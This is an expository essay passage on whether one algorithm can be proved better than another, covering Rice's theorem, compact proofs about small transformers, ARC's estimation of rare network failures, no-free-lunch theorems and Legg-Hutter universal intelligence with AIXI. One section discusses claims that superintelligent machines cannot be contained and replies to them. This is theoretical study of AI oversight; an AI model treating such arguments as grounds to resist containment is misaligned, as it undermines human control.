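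These results apply to the hardest circuits, and real ones may be much easier. Chip designers, for example, routinely use computers to prove that two versions of a circuit agree on every input. Counting is hardest when the two totals are almost equal. If B is ten percentage points ahead, as in the earlier example, a modest random sample will probably show it.

### Building in the guarantee

Melo and colleagues recommend designing systems that are certain to have a desired property, instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. In one of their designs, a judge program checks each output of a network and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. They aim to keep an AI system in line with human preferences, but a similar design can guarantee that one algorithm is never worse than another.

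Suppose a judge can always tell whether an answer is right. Let C run B first, return B's answer if the judge accepts it, and otherwise return A's answer. We can know that C does no worse than A on any input without reading the code of A or B. C dominates A if B is right on at least one input where A is wrong.

This is practical when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, the judge can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. It doesn't help with yes/no questions, because a judge that could check whether "yes" is right could answer the question itself. C can also take longer than A, which matters if the score depends on speed.

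### Is superhuman intelligence undecidable?

In a 2021 journal paper, Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They count "display superintelligence" among the properties that no program can always recognise. The Max Planck Society's press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* repeated the claim for a wider audience.

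Their main argument is about whether a machine will harm people. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary machine and then causes harm, so it is harmful exactly when the machine halts. A method that always recognised harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem. They then assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, and conclude that nobody can guarantee that such a machine will be contained.

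In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied that engineers work with particular programs. They compare this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have also verified that an operating system correctly implements its specification. CSER questions the assumption that a superintelligent machine will run arbitrary programs, because its designers could build it not to.

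The undecidability of "does B dominate A?" means only that no single method finds the answer for every pair of programs. Any one pair has a fixed answer, and a program that just prints that answer exists, even if we don't know whether it should print "yes" or "no". CSER's reply does not show that every particular case is provable, since any given system of proof cannot prove some true cases. It also acknowledges that complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice.

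Fox makes a different objection, that intelligence may not be a property of behaviour in Rice's sense. He imagines ChatGPT taking a year to answer each question. Its answers would be the same, but people would probably think it less intelligent. If intelligence requires a certain speed, two programs with identical outputs can differ in intelligence, and Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox therefore calls the conclusion of Alfonseca and colleagues mistaken and considers it an open question whether intelligence is decidable.

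Fox has found a gap in the proof, but a speed requirement does not by itself make a property decidable. In the example with M, B needs only enough time to run M for *n* steps. If the time limit allows that, "right on every input within the time limit" is still undecidable, because B has this property only if M never halts. Whether intelligence is decidable depends on how we define it. A computer can decide whether an algorithm is "right on at least 90% of the 64-bit questions, with no more than a billion steps for each" by running it on every question and counting the steps.

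### Agents with a budget

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a scoring rule and a budget of computing time, memory and other resources. To qualify, an agent must satisfy nine conditions. The first, breadth, requires at least a certain probability of reaching a certain score on a randomly chosen task. Others include transfer from earlier tasks and robustness to small changes.

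In Theorem 7.1, Majumdar states that no program that reads the description of an agent within the budget can always decide correctly whether the agent meets this definition. Majumdar proves this by applying Rice's theorem, reasoning that the definition depends only on the agent's behaviour and that some agents meet it while others do not.

Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never halt, and its proof relies on a program that runs an arbitrary machine M until M halts. An agent with a fixed budget must stop when its budget runs out, whether or not M has halted. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a class that contains only such agents.

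The conclusion is false in a simple case. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks with known probabilities and computable scores, and each run of an agent takes at most a million steps. A computer can run any agent on every task in about a billion steps, not counting the overhead of simulation, and add up the probabilities of the tasks on which the agent scores well enough. If agents or tasks use coin tosses, the computer can go through all the possible results. This settles whether the agent meets the breadth condition, and a finite calculation also settles the remaining conditions when everything they refer to is finite. Majumdar's own framework allows finite families of tasks.

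Undecidability can return if there are infinitely many tasks and the budget grows with their size. But if agents always stop and the scores and probabilities are computable, a computer can still estimate an agent's chance of success to any desired accuracy. Breadth might then remain undecided only for an agent whose chance of success exactly equals the required probability.

Majumdar also says that the certifier should have to work with limited computation. An agent limited to a million steps can't run a billion steps of tests on its successor. This is a serious practical obstacle, but like the results for circuits, it concerns how much computation is needed, and Rice's theorem does not establish it. So the theorem does not support Majumdar's conclusion that self-improvement based on internal certification is ill-posed. A self-improving system does not need to certify every possible agent.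 The proposed Gödel machine, for instance, would rewrite itself only after proving that one particular change was worthwhile. Majumdar's separate results on how generality depends on the probabilities of the tasks do not rely on this theorem.

### Undecidable does not mean false

An optimal algorithm may still exist even though no program can always tell whether an algorithm is optimal. For example, adding any two whole numbers correctly is a non-trivial property of behaviour, so no program can always tell whether another program has it. But programs that add correctly exist, and mathematicians can prove that particular ones are correct. In the earlier example, B is flawless if M never halts.

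To show that every algorithm fails somewhere, we need a set of questions that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, such as whether each possible machine halts. Any algorithm A that always gives an answer must get infinitely many of these wrong. If A made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could correct them all with a lookup table and solve the halting problem.

Even here, one algorithm can be better than another. If B gives the same answers as A but corrects one of A's mistakes, then B dominates A, although B is still wrong infinitely often. For these questions, every algorithm that always answers can be improved in this way, so none is best.

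### Proofs about a particular network

The theorems leave open how much someone can prove about a particular neural network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small versions of the transformers behind modern language models. They trained 151 of these networks, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs was 99.92%.

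They first worked out how the networks found the largest number. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input affects the output. These networks gave larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copied the number that received the most. The order of the numbers made little difference.

Gross and colleagues then turned this explanation into proofs. Each proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights (the numbers set by training) and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this kind, the result can't exceed that network's true accuracy. The proof assumes that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover lowers accuracy as much as possible.

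They created 102 such strategies. The table gives the average guaranteed accuracy for three of them, with the approximate number of arithmetic operations for each network.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network into its main parts | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

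The second strategy examines only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and derives a bound for all the rest. This takes about four million times less work than trying every input, and the guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. The third strategy takes even less work, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation does not fully match what the network does. In the worst variants, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%, which is too low to be useful.

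Gross and colleagues identify unexplained noise as the main difficulty. The noise in each part of a network may be small, and in practice much of it may cancel out. But a proof that does not explain the noise must allow for the worst combination, and the possible error grows from one part to the next. This is a discouraging sign for large networks, which have many more parts.

Such a proof gives a lower bound on average accuracy, so it can support a claim about weighted averages but not, by itself, a claim of dominance. To prove that B has the higher average, we need a lower bound for B above an upper bound for A. Suppose that B is right on 80% of questions and A on 70%, and that each bound is off by 4.6 points. The bounds then prove that B scores at least 75.4% and A at most 74.6%, which is just enough. If they were off by 30 points, we couldn't use them to determine which algorithm had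 the higher average.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) repurposes the method as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

### Estimates without sampling

Another approach aims for an accurate estimate without a guarantee. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, adopted the goal of beating random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains this programme, in which an algorithm would estimate a network's average output from the network's structure instead of running it on many random inputs and averaging the results.

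For example, suppose that one unit of a network outputs 3*u* + 4*v*, where *u* and *v* are independent, bell-shaped random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the output is 3² + 4² = 25, which we can calculate without trying any inputs. An estimate from 1,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 1.1. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, for which we usually have to approximate such calculations.

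ARC's researchers believe something similar is possible very generally. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes their "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that a method based on structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. Nobody has to understand the explanation such a method uses. According to *competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to calculate an estimate.

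*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports the conjecture in a simple case. It studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer of units feeds the next. For wide MLPs with random weights, it presents a method that estimates the average output or error substantially more efficiently than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method never runs the network.

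These networks are untrained, so they have no skills to compare. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) likens the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with trained networks still to be covered. Researchers have yet to fully explain even the very small trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters. A practical way to measure progress on them is to compare the error of a structural estimate with the error of sampling for the same amount of computing.

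If the approach can be extended to capable networks, it could be most useful for rare mistakes. A tester who samples at random has almost no chance of finding the one question on which B′ fails. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes using what a network has learned to estimate how often it will fail badly, even if no sample has shown such a failure. An accurate estimate of the failure rate for B′ would be higher than for B by about one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ questions. That would be more than enough for comparing averages, but a claim of dominance would still need a proof that B never loses to A.

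## Is any algorithm better when all problems count equally?

Comparing algorithms by their averages requires deciding how much weight each problem gets. If every problem gets the same weight, which seems like the neutral choice, no algorithm has a higher average than any other. Computer scientists call the results behind this claim the no-free-lunch theorems.

A "problem" here means a complete answer key, which lists the one right answer to every question in the 64-bit example. Counting all problems equally means averaging over every possible key, including keys on which 7 is not a prime number.

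Suppose B gets 80% of questions right on the real answer key and A gets 70%. Now reverse the right answer to every question on which they disagree. Each question that only B got right becomes one that only A gets right, and vice versa, so A scores 80% and B scores 70%. This reversal pairs every possible key with exactly one other, so A beats B on as many keys as B beats A. Averaged over all keys, each algorithm is right half the time.

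### Three points and eight labellings

Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, when all problems count equally, an algorithm that learns from examples does no better than A and B, which do not learn. A learner here is any rule that takes some inputs with their correct labels and predicts the labels of other inputs.

Suppose there are three points, each labelled yes (Y) or no (N). The learner sees the labels of points 1 and 2 and predicts the label of point 3. The table lists all eight labellings and the results of three learners. "Repeat" predicts the label of point 2, "Reverse" predicts the opposite, and "Always yes" predicts yes regardless of the data.

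| Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 (unseen) | Repeat | Reverse | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Y | Y | right | wrong | right |
| Y | Y | N | wrong | right | wrong |
| Y | N | Y | wrong | right | right |
| Y | N | N | right | wrong | wrong |
| N | Y | Y | right | wrong | right |
| N | Y | N | wrong | right | wrong |
| N | N | Y | wrong | right | right |
| N | N | N | right | wrong | wrong |

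Each learner is right in four cases out of eight. The labellings form four pairs that differ only at point 3. Within a pair, the learner is given the same two labels, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for one labelling and wrong for the other. The same reasoning applies to all 16 rules that turn two known labels into a prediction.

The learners also have the same spread of results. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 ways to predict each day from the days before it. Each way makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history.

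Wolpert's theorem generalises this to any finite set of inputs, and to labels that are partly random. Any two learners have the same expected error on unseen inputs when averaged over all labellings with equal weight. Learners can still differ on inputs they have seen. If we also scored points 1 and 2 in the table, a learner that remembered their labels would get 2.5 points right on average, and "Always yes" would get 1.5. Memory helps much less in a large domain, since the learner has seen only a tiny fraction of the inputs.

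The theorem also assumes a suitable scoring rule, such as one that marks each answer right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) notes that learners differ under other rules, such as squared error. If yes is 1 and no is 0, a learner that always predicts ½ has a squared error of ¼ every time, while one that predicts either 0 or 1 averages ½. The first learner has a lower error even though it has learned nothing from the data.

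### Searching for a prize

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the idea to search. A search algorithm looks for a good candidate, such as a cheap delivery route, by checking one candidate at a time. An unknown function *f* gives each candidate a value, and the algorithm can use the values it has found to choose where to look next. The theorem assumes that

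- there are finitely many candidates and possible values;
- the algorithm never checks the same candidate twice;
- the score depends only on the values it finds, and not, for instance, on computing time;
- every possible function counts equally.

For any algorithms A and B, any number *m* of checks and any such score Φ, it follows that

$$\sum_f E(\Phi \mid f, m, A) = \sum_f E(\Phi \mid f, m, B).$$

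When all functions count equally, the values already found carry no information about the rest, so it doesn't matter which candidate an algorithm tries next. For example, Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that an algorithm looking for the lowest point of a landscape does no better by heading downhill than by heading uphill, averaged over all landscapes.

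By the theorem, the two algorithms have equal averages, but one can still win on more problems than the other. Suppose that one of three boxes contains a prize. Algorithm A opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3, and algorithm B opens them in the order 2, 3, 1.

| Prize is in | Boxes A opens | Boxes B opens |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Box 3 | 3 | 2 |

A and B both open two boxes on average, but B finds the prize sooner in two cases out of three. A third algorithm, C, which opens the boxes in the order 3, 1, 2, beats B equally often, and A beats C equally often. Each algorithm beats one of the others and loses to the other, so counting wins doesn't rank them. Wolpert acknowledges that the theorems don't cover head-to-head comparisons, and he speculates that such comparisons might one day justify some widely used methods.

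### Test results under equal weights

Researchers often choose between learners by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, test each learner on it and pick the one that does best. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst. For a fixed set of learners, each procedure turns data into predictions, so it is itself a learner. The theorem therefore applies to both, and they have the same average error over all labellings.

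This is a problem for anyone who wants to compare A and B by testing them. Suppose each problem is an input, labeled yes if B does better on it than A. One learner predicts that B will keep winning because it has won most of the tests so far, and another predicts that B will start losing. Wolpert illustrates this with two professors who design search algorithms. If every pattern of wins counts equally, the professor with the better record is no more likely to win next time.

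The theorems cover an AI system that contains many algorithms and chooses among them, just as they cover cross-validation, because the rule for choosing is part of the system's algorithm. Yampolskiy (2021) suggests otherwise in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*.

### Agents in environments that never repeat

An agent that receives rewards as it acts might learn during the test which actions earn rewards. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a no-free-lunch result for this case too. His environments are finite state machines, each with a table that gives the next state, an observation and a reward for every state and action. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and an agent's measured intelligence is its average reward over all the machines.

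Hibbard adds the conditions that a machine never returns to a state it has left and that the test ends before the machine runs out of new states. He states in Proposition 2 that every agent then has the same measured intelligence, equal to the unweighted average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores one half.

To see why, suppose we change one reward in the table, for one action in one state, from 0 to 1. The result is another machine in the set. The agent behaves identically in both machines until it reaches that entry, because its observations up to then are the same, and it can reach the entry only once. Each machine with a 0 in that entry therefore has a counterpart with a 1 there and no other difference, so the agent is equally likely to receive either reward. The same is true of every entry in the table.

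The proof fails if states can repeat. For example, suppose a machine has a single state and two buttons, each of which always gives a reward of 0 or always gives a reward of 1. There are four such machines. One agent presses the left button, then presses it again if the reward was 1 and switches to the right button if it was 0. Over two turns, its total reward averages 1.25 across the four machines, while an agent that always presses left averages 1. Under Hibbard's condition, the second turn takes place in a new state with its own two buttons, and both agents average 1.

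Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from ever returning to exactly the same state. People still learn by recognising that a new situation resembles an old one. This works only if similar situations tend to have similar results, which they do not when all machines count equally. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure of intelligence must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

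### Dominance over all computable environments

Dominance needs no weights, but it can't rank agents across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent and any rival, some computable environment rewards the agent and punishes the rival, so neither dominates the other. That environment can be a machine with finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

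AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments. Before Leike and Hutter's theorem, researchers saw the fact that no other agent dominates AIXI as a point in its favour. The theorem shows that this is true of every agent, so it is no reason to prefer AIXI.

One algorithm can again dominate another if the score is coarser. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by Belot (2021) on programs that predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s, where the score records only whether a program performs well on a sequence. Under several standards of performing well, for every program there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and more, so no program is best.

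### The argument against an intelligence explosion

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines that design better machines soon far surpass human abilities. He said that no algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems, so general intelligence doesn't exist and all intelligence is specific to particular kinds of problem.

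Critics answer that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern, and nobody can do well on those. A machine that outperformed people on every problem this universe presents would be just as formidable if it failed on random ones. Chollet's argument would also lead to the false conclusion that a person is no more intelligent than a mouse, since the two perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

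In a 2019 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet later conceded that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which the tasks relevant to our universe would not fit. He then asks how far human ability extends beyond the tasks people evolved to handle. One of his examples is planning a route through a set of cities. People are good at finding short routes, but when asked for the longest one, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited city.

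That is fair evidence that human intelligence is better suited to some problems than others. But an argument against an intelligence explosion would need to show a limit on how far a machine could surpass us on the problems people care about, and this evidence doesn't show one.

### Which sets of problems have no free lunch?

Researchers including Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint have since worked out when the search theorem holds. If the problems in some set count equally and all others are ignored, all search algorithms tie exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's values among the candidates always produces a problem in the set.

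In the three-box example, the set of problems is closed because moving the prize gives another problem in the set. If the prize is never in box 3, the set is no longer closed. Opening the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 then takes 1.5 boxes on average, and the order 3, 1, 2 takes 2.5.

Few sets of functions are closed. With three candidates and yes/no values, there are eight functions, which form 255 non-empty sets. A closed set that contains one function with a given number of yeses must contain every function with that number, so only 15 of the 255 sets are closed. With ten candidates, 2,047 of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ sets are closed.

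Ordinary tasks such as recognising objects in pictures do not look closed either. A closed set would give equal weight to the same tasks with every picture's pixels scrambled in one fixed way. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a device permanently reorders the million or so fibres of an infant's optic nerve. No information is lost, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Human vision relies on neighbouring points tending to belong together.

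### Random labels and real data

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes the corresponding objection for learning. If all labellings count equally, a thousand years of blue skies are no evidence that the sky will be blue tomorrow rather than green.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains this through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so almost no long string has a short program. At most one string in 524,288 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Weighting all problems equally therefore gives nearly all the weight to labellings with no pattern to learn.

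They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random and a program of *K* bits can specify the model, then with *n* labels the model can save at most about *K*/*n* bits per label compared with guessing. For example, a model of a million bits that predicts ten million random yes/no labels still leaves at least 0.9 bits of uncertainty per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Any saving comes from memorising some of the labels, since random labels have no pattern to find.

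Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on a range of datasets and used them to compress the labels. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels took far less space than a plain list, even after counting the size of the network. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and trained networks designed for pictures on them. The networks still learned, and the researchers proved bounds that accounted for most of their accuracy. A learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others, can therefore help in fields its designers didn't have in mind.

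The evidence comes from datasets that somebody thought worth collecting, so they probably contain more pattern than the world at large. But the problems in these datasets are the ones that matter for comparing algorithms that people will use.

### Why unequal weights are not enough

Wolpert accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed, and says the theorems never recommended equal weights. He objects that unequal weights alone do not favour any particular algorithm. An algorithm's average is the sum, over all problems, of each problem's weight times the algorithm's score on it, so the average depends on whether the heavy weights fall on problems the algorithm does well on.

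If the two labellings in the table of eight whose labels all agree, YYY and NNN, count double, "Repeat" is right 60% of the time, "Reverse" 40% and "Always yes" 50%. If the two alternating labellings, YNY and NYN, count double instead, "Repeat" falls to 40% and "Reverse" rises to 60%. These two unequal weightings rank the learners in opposite orders.

Wolpert also proves that algorithms tie again if we average over all possible weightings. He takes this to mean that anyone who prefers an algorithm must justify the weighting that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging equally over all weightings only repeats the original assumption one level up. They cite Rao and colleagues (1995), who describe a world where all labellings are equally likely as one in which learning is impossible by definition. They think Wolpert is the one who must justify assuming such a world.

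Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right that nobody has to start from equal weights. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no weights, that every learner does badly in some situation where another does well. They also point out that many standard methods take assumptions as an input alongside the data, and that we can judge such a method by how well it does when those assumptions hold. But this comparison also depends on a choice about which problems matter.

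"B is better than A over all inputs" therefore has no definite meaning as a claim about averages until someone specifies how much each problem counts. The 64-bit example already included such a choice, because fixing one right answer to each question gave all the weight to a single answer key. When nobody knows which problems will come up, a natural proposal is to give simpler ones more weight, but Hibbard, as well as Leike and Hutter, have shown that the resulting scores can depend heavily on the reference machine used to measure simplicity.

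## Can simplicity decide how much each problem counts?

Intelligence tests already reward a preference for simplicity. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Examiners still mark 58 as wrong because they expect people to choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle called Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of machine intelligence that rewards agents, on average, for using this principle, so they gave simpler environments more weight.

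### A weighted sum over all computable environments

Their measure, which they call universal intelligence, formalises the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where

- μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward;
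- *V* is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1;
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on a chosen reference machine.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about 1/1,000,000.

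*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives an example of an environment with limited total reward. On each turn a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and the agent presses one of three buttons. Pressing the button that matches the ball earns 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. An agent that always matches the ball earns 1 in total, and an agent that always presses the first button earns 1/3 on average. Half of the possible reward depends on the first press, so an agent that needs ten turns to learn the rule has missed most of it.

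The weights sum to at most one because Legg and Hutter use a "prefix" machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. Suppose we toss a coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The sequence begins with a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). It can't begin with two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other, so the probabilities of all the programs sum to at most one. Each environment's weight is the probability of its shortest program, so the weights also sum to at most one.

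In the following invented example, three environments have the programs 0, 10 and 110, and any other programs begin with 111.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| E2 | 10 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| E3 | 110 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

From these three environments, A gets 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.475 and B gets 0.35 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.65.

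The measure can rank a simple generalist above a strong specialist. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the chess computer, with a very simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action, usually repeats the best action and occasionally tries a random one. Deep Blue would earn far more reward at chess, but chess has little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. The learner picks up simple patterns in a great many environments where Deep Blue would do nothing useful, so Legg and Hutter conclude that it has the higher universal intelligence.

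They rank some other agents in the same way. In one environment, for example, an agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The simple learner can't discover this, because its table ignores its earlier actions. A version that remembers two turns can learn this as well as the patterns the simple learner finds, so it ranks higher.

### Almost all the weight is in finitely many environments

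B's lead over A in the table is 0.175. There may be infinitely many other environments, but all their programs begin with 111, so their combined weight is at most 1/8, or 0.125. Even if A earned the maximum in all of them and B earned nothing, B would still be ahead, so the three tests are enough to decide the comparison.

Hibbard remarks that on any reference machine, all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score comes from a finite number of environments, because the weights have a finite sum. If we add them up one at a time, the total of the remaining weights eventually falls below any margin we choose, such as 0.001. If B then leads by more than 0.001 on the environments already counted, A cannot overtake it on the rest.

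Each trial can also be finite if later rewards count for less according to a fixed schedule, as in Hibbard's version of the measure. A tester can then stop once the remaining turns carry too little weight to matter. Legg and Hutter instead require that total reward never exceed 1, but this doesn't determine when a tester can stop, because an environment might give no reward until the millionth turn.

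So an infinite number of environments does not by itself prevent a finite comparison. The remaining difficulty is finding the environments that have most of the weight.

### No program can always find them

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no program can calculate it for every object. A tester who finds a 50-bit program for an environment knows the environment's complexity is at most 50 bits. To show that it is exactly 50, the tester would have to rule out all shorter programs, some of which may run for a very long time before producing anything, or run forever.

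It might still be possible to find a sufficient set of environments without knowing their exact weights. However, we can prove that no program does this for every margin. Legg and Hutter number the environments 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define the complexity of an environment as the complexity of its number. Suppose a program F takes any whole number *n* and prints a finite list of environments such that all those not on the list have a combined weight below 2^(−*n*). The argument then goes as follows:

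1. An environment with complexity *n* or less has a weight of at least 2^(−*n*), so it must be on F's list.
2. The smallest number that is not on the list therefore has a complexity greater than *n*.
3. But a short program can print this number by running F on *n* and looking for the first gap in the list.
4. If F is 10,000 bits long and *n* is 20,000, this program needs little more than 10,000 bits, because writing down the number 20,000 takes only a few dozen.
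5. The number would then have a complexity of more than 20,000 and also a program of about 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. So F cannot exist.

The proof doesn't rule out deciding particular cases. The table above is one such case, because we know enough about the reference machine to limit the weight of everything else. On a typical machine, much of the remaining weight may seem to belong to programs that are still running, and the tester can't tell which will eventually produce an environment.

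The earlier method of comparing weighted averages to any accuracy fails here because a computer can't calculate weights based on Kolmogorov complexity. It works again if we replace Kolmogorov complexity with something computable. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) suggests Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps counts as 30 bits. Once we have found one program that works, any program that runs long enough will have a higher total, so the search for the lowest total can stop.

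### One environment with half the weight

The finite set also depends on the reference machine, and a bad choice can reduce it to almost nothing. Hibbard's Proposition 1 states that for any environment μ and any positive number ε, there is a reference machine on which every agent π has

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V_\mu^\pi \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}V_\mu^\pi + \varepsilon.$$

On such a machine, an agent's intelligence is hardly more than half its score in one environment. To prove this, Hibbard takes an ordinary reference machine U₀, chooses *n* large enough that 2^(−*n*) is less than ε, and defines a new machine as follows:

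- The program "1" produces μ.
- A program that starts with between 1 and *n* zeros followed by a 1 never halts.
- A program that consists of *n* + 1 zeros followed by *p* does whatever *p* does on U₀.

The new machine can still produce every environment. The shortest program for μ is one bit long, so μ has a weight of 1/2. The shortest program for every other environment is *n* + 1 bits longer than before, which divides that environment's weight by 2^(*n*+1). Since these weights summed to at most one on U₀, they now sum to less than ε.

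We can use this machine to reverse the order of A and B. Let μ be E1, the only environment in the table where A does better, and let *n* be 5. A then scores at least half of 0.8, which is 0.4. B gets half of 0.7, which is 0.35, and at most 1/64 from everything else, so its total is below 0.37. E1 had a weight of 1/2 on the old machine too, so A is now ahead because the new machine gives all the other environments almost no weight.

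The same method works for any two agents if each does better than the other in at least one environment. Over all computable environments, this is true of any two deterministic agents that act differently after some history both would reach. Either agent can therefore rank higher, depending on the reference machine.

The 64-bit questions show how extreme this can be. Each question can be treated as an environment that gives a reward of 1 for the right answer. Suppose the reference machine gives half of all the weight to the question x. An algorithm that is right only about x then scores at least 1/2, while one that is wrong only about x, and right about the other 1.8 × 10¹⁹ questions, scores almost nothing.

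### A machine on which doing nothing is nearly optimal

Leike and Hutter proved a stronger result about the theoretical agent AIXI. The reward that AIXI expects from an action depends on the weight of each environment. The reference machine sets those weights, so there is a different AIXI for each machine. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence when the measure uses the same machine as AIXI does, but they showed that it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different one. They also showed that any agent a computer can run will score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine.

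Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable agent π, such as one that never does anything, they define a trap, an environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, the trap never gives any reward again. They then construct a set of weights under which the trap counts for far more than the ordinary mixture, in the ratio 1 to ε.

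Suppose that ε is 0.1 and AIXI has done nothing so far. It gives the trap a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%, and the ordinary mixture about 9%. In the trap, any action would end all reward, so AIXI can't expect more than about 9% of the maximum reward from acting. If it expects more than 10% from continuing to do nothing, it will do nothing. Experience can't correct this belief, because the trap and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations as long as AIXI does nothing.

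Leike and Hutter can bring AIXI's expected reward as close as they like to that of π in every environment by making ε small enough. If π is one of the worst agents by an ordinary measure, this AIXI is nearly as bad by the same measure. If we measure intelligence with the dogmatic weights instead, AIXI has the highest possible score, and the agent that does nothing scores almost as high. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

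The choice of reference machine can greatly change a problem's weight even when it has little effect on the problem's complexity. If a 100-bit program lets one machine imitate another, switching between them adds at most 100 bits to the complexity of anything, which is a small change for an object whose complexity is a million bits. But each added bit halves the weight, so a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

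When an algorithm only predicts a sequence, even a change of this size can increase the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, according to Leike and Hutter, because the predictor sees the right answer after every guess and can correct its beliefs. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter mention that building extra exploration into AIXI can alleviate its problem, but this does not determine which reference machine to use when comparing two agents.

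### The case for natural machines

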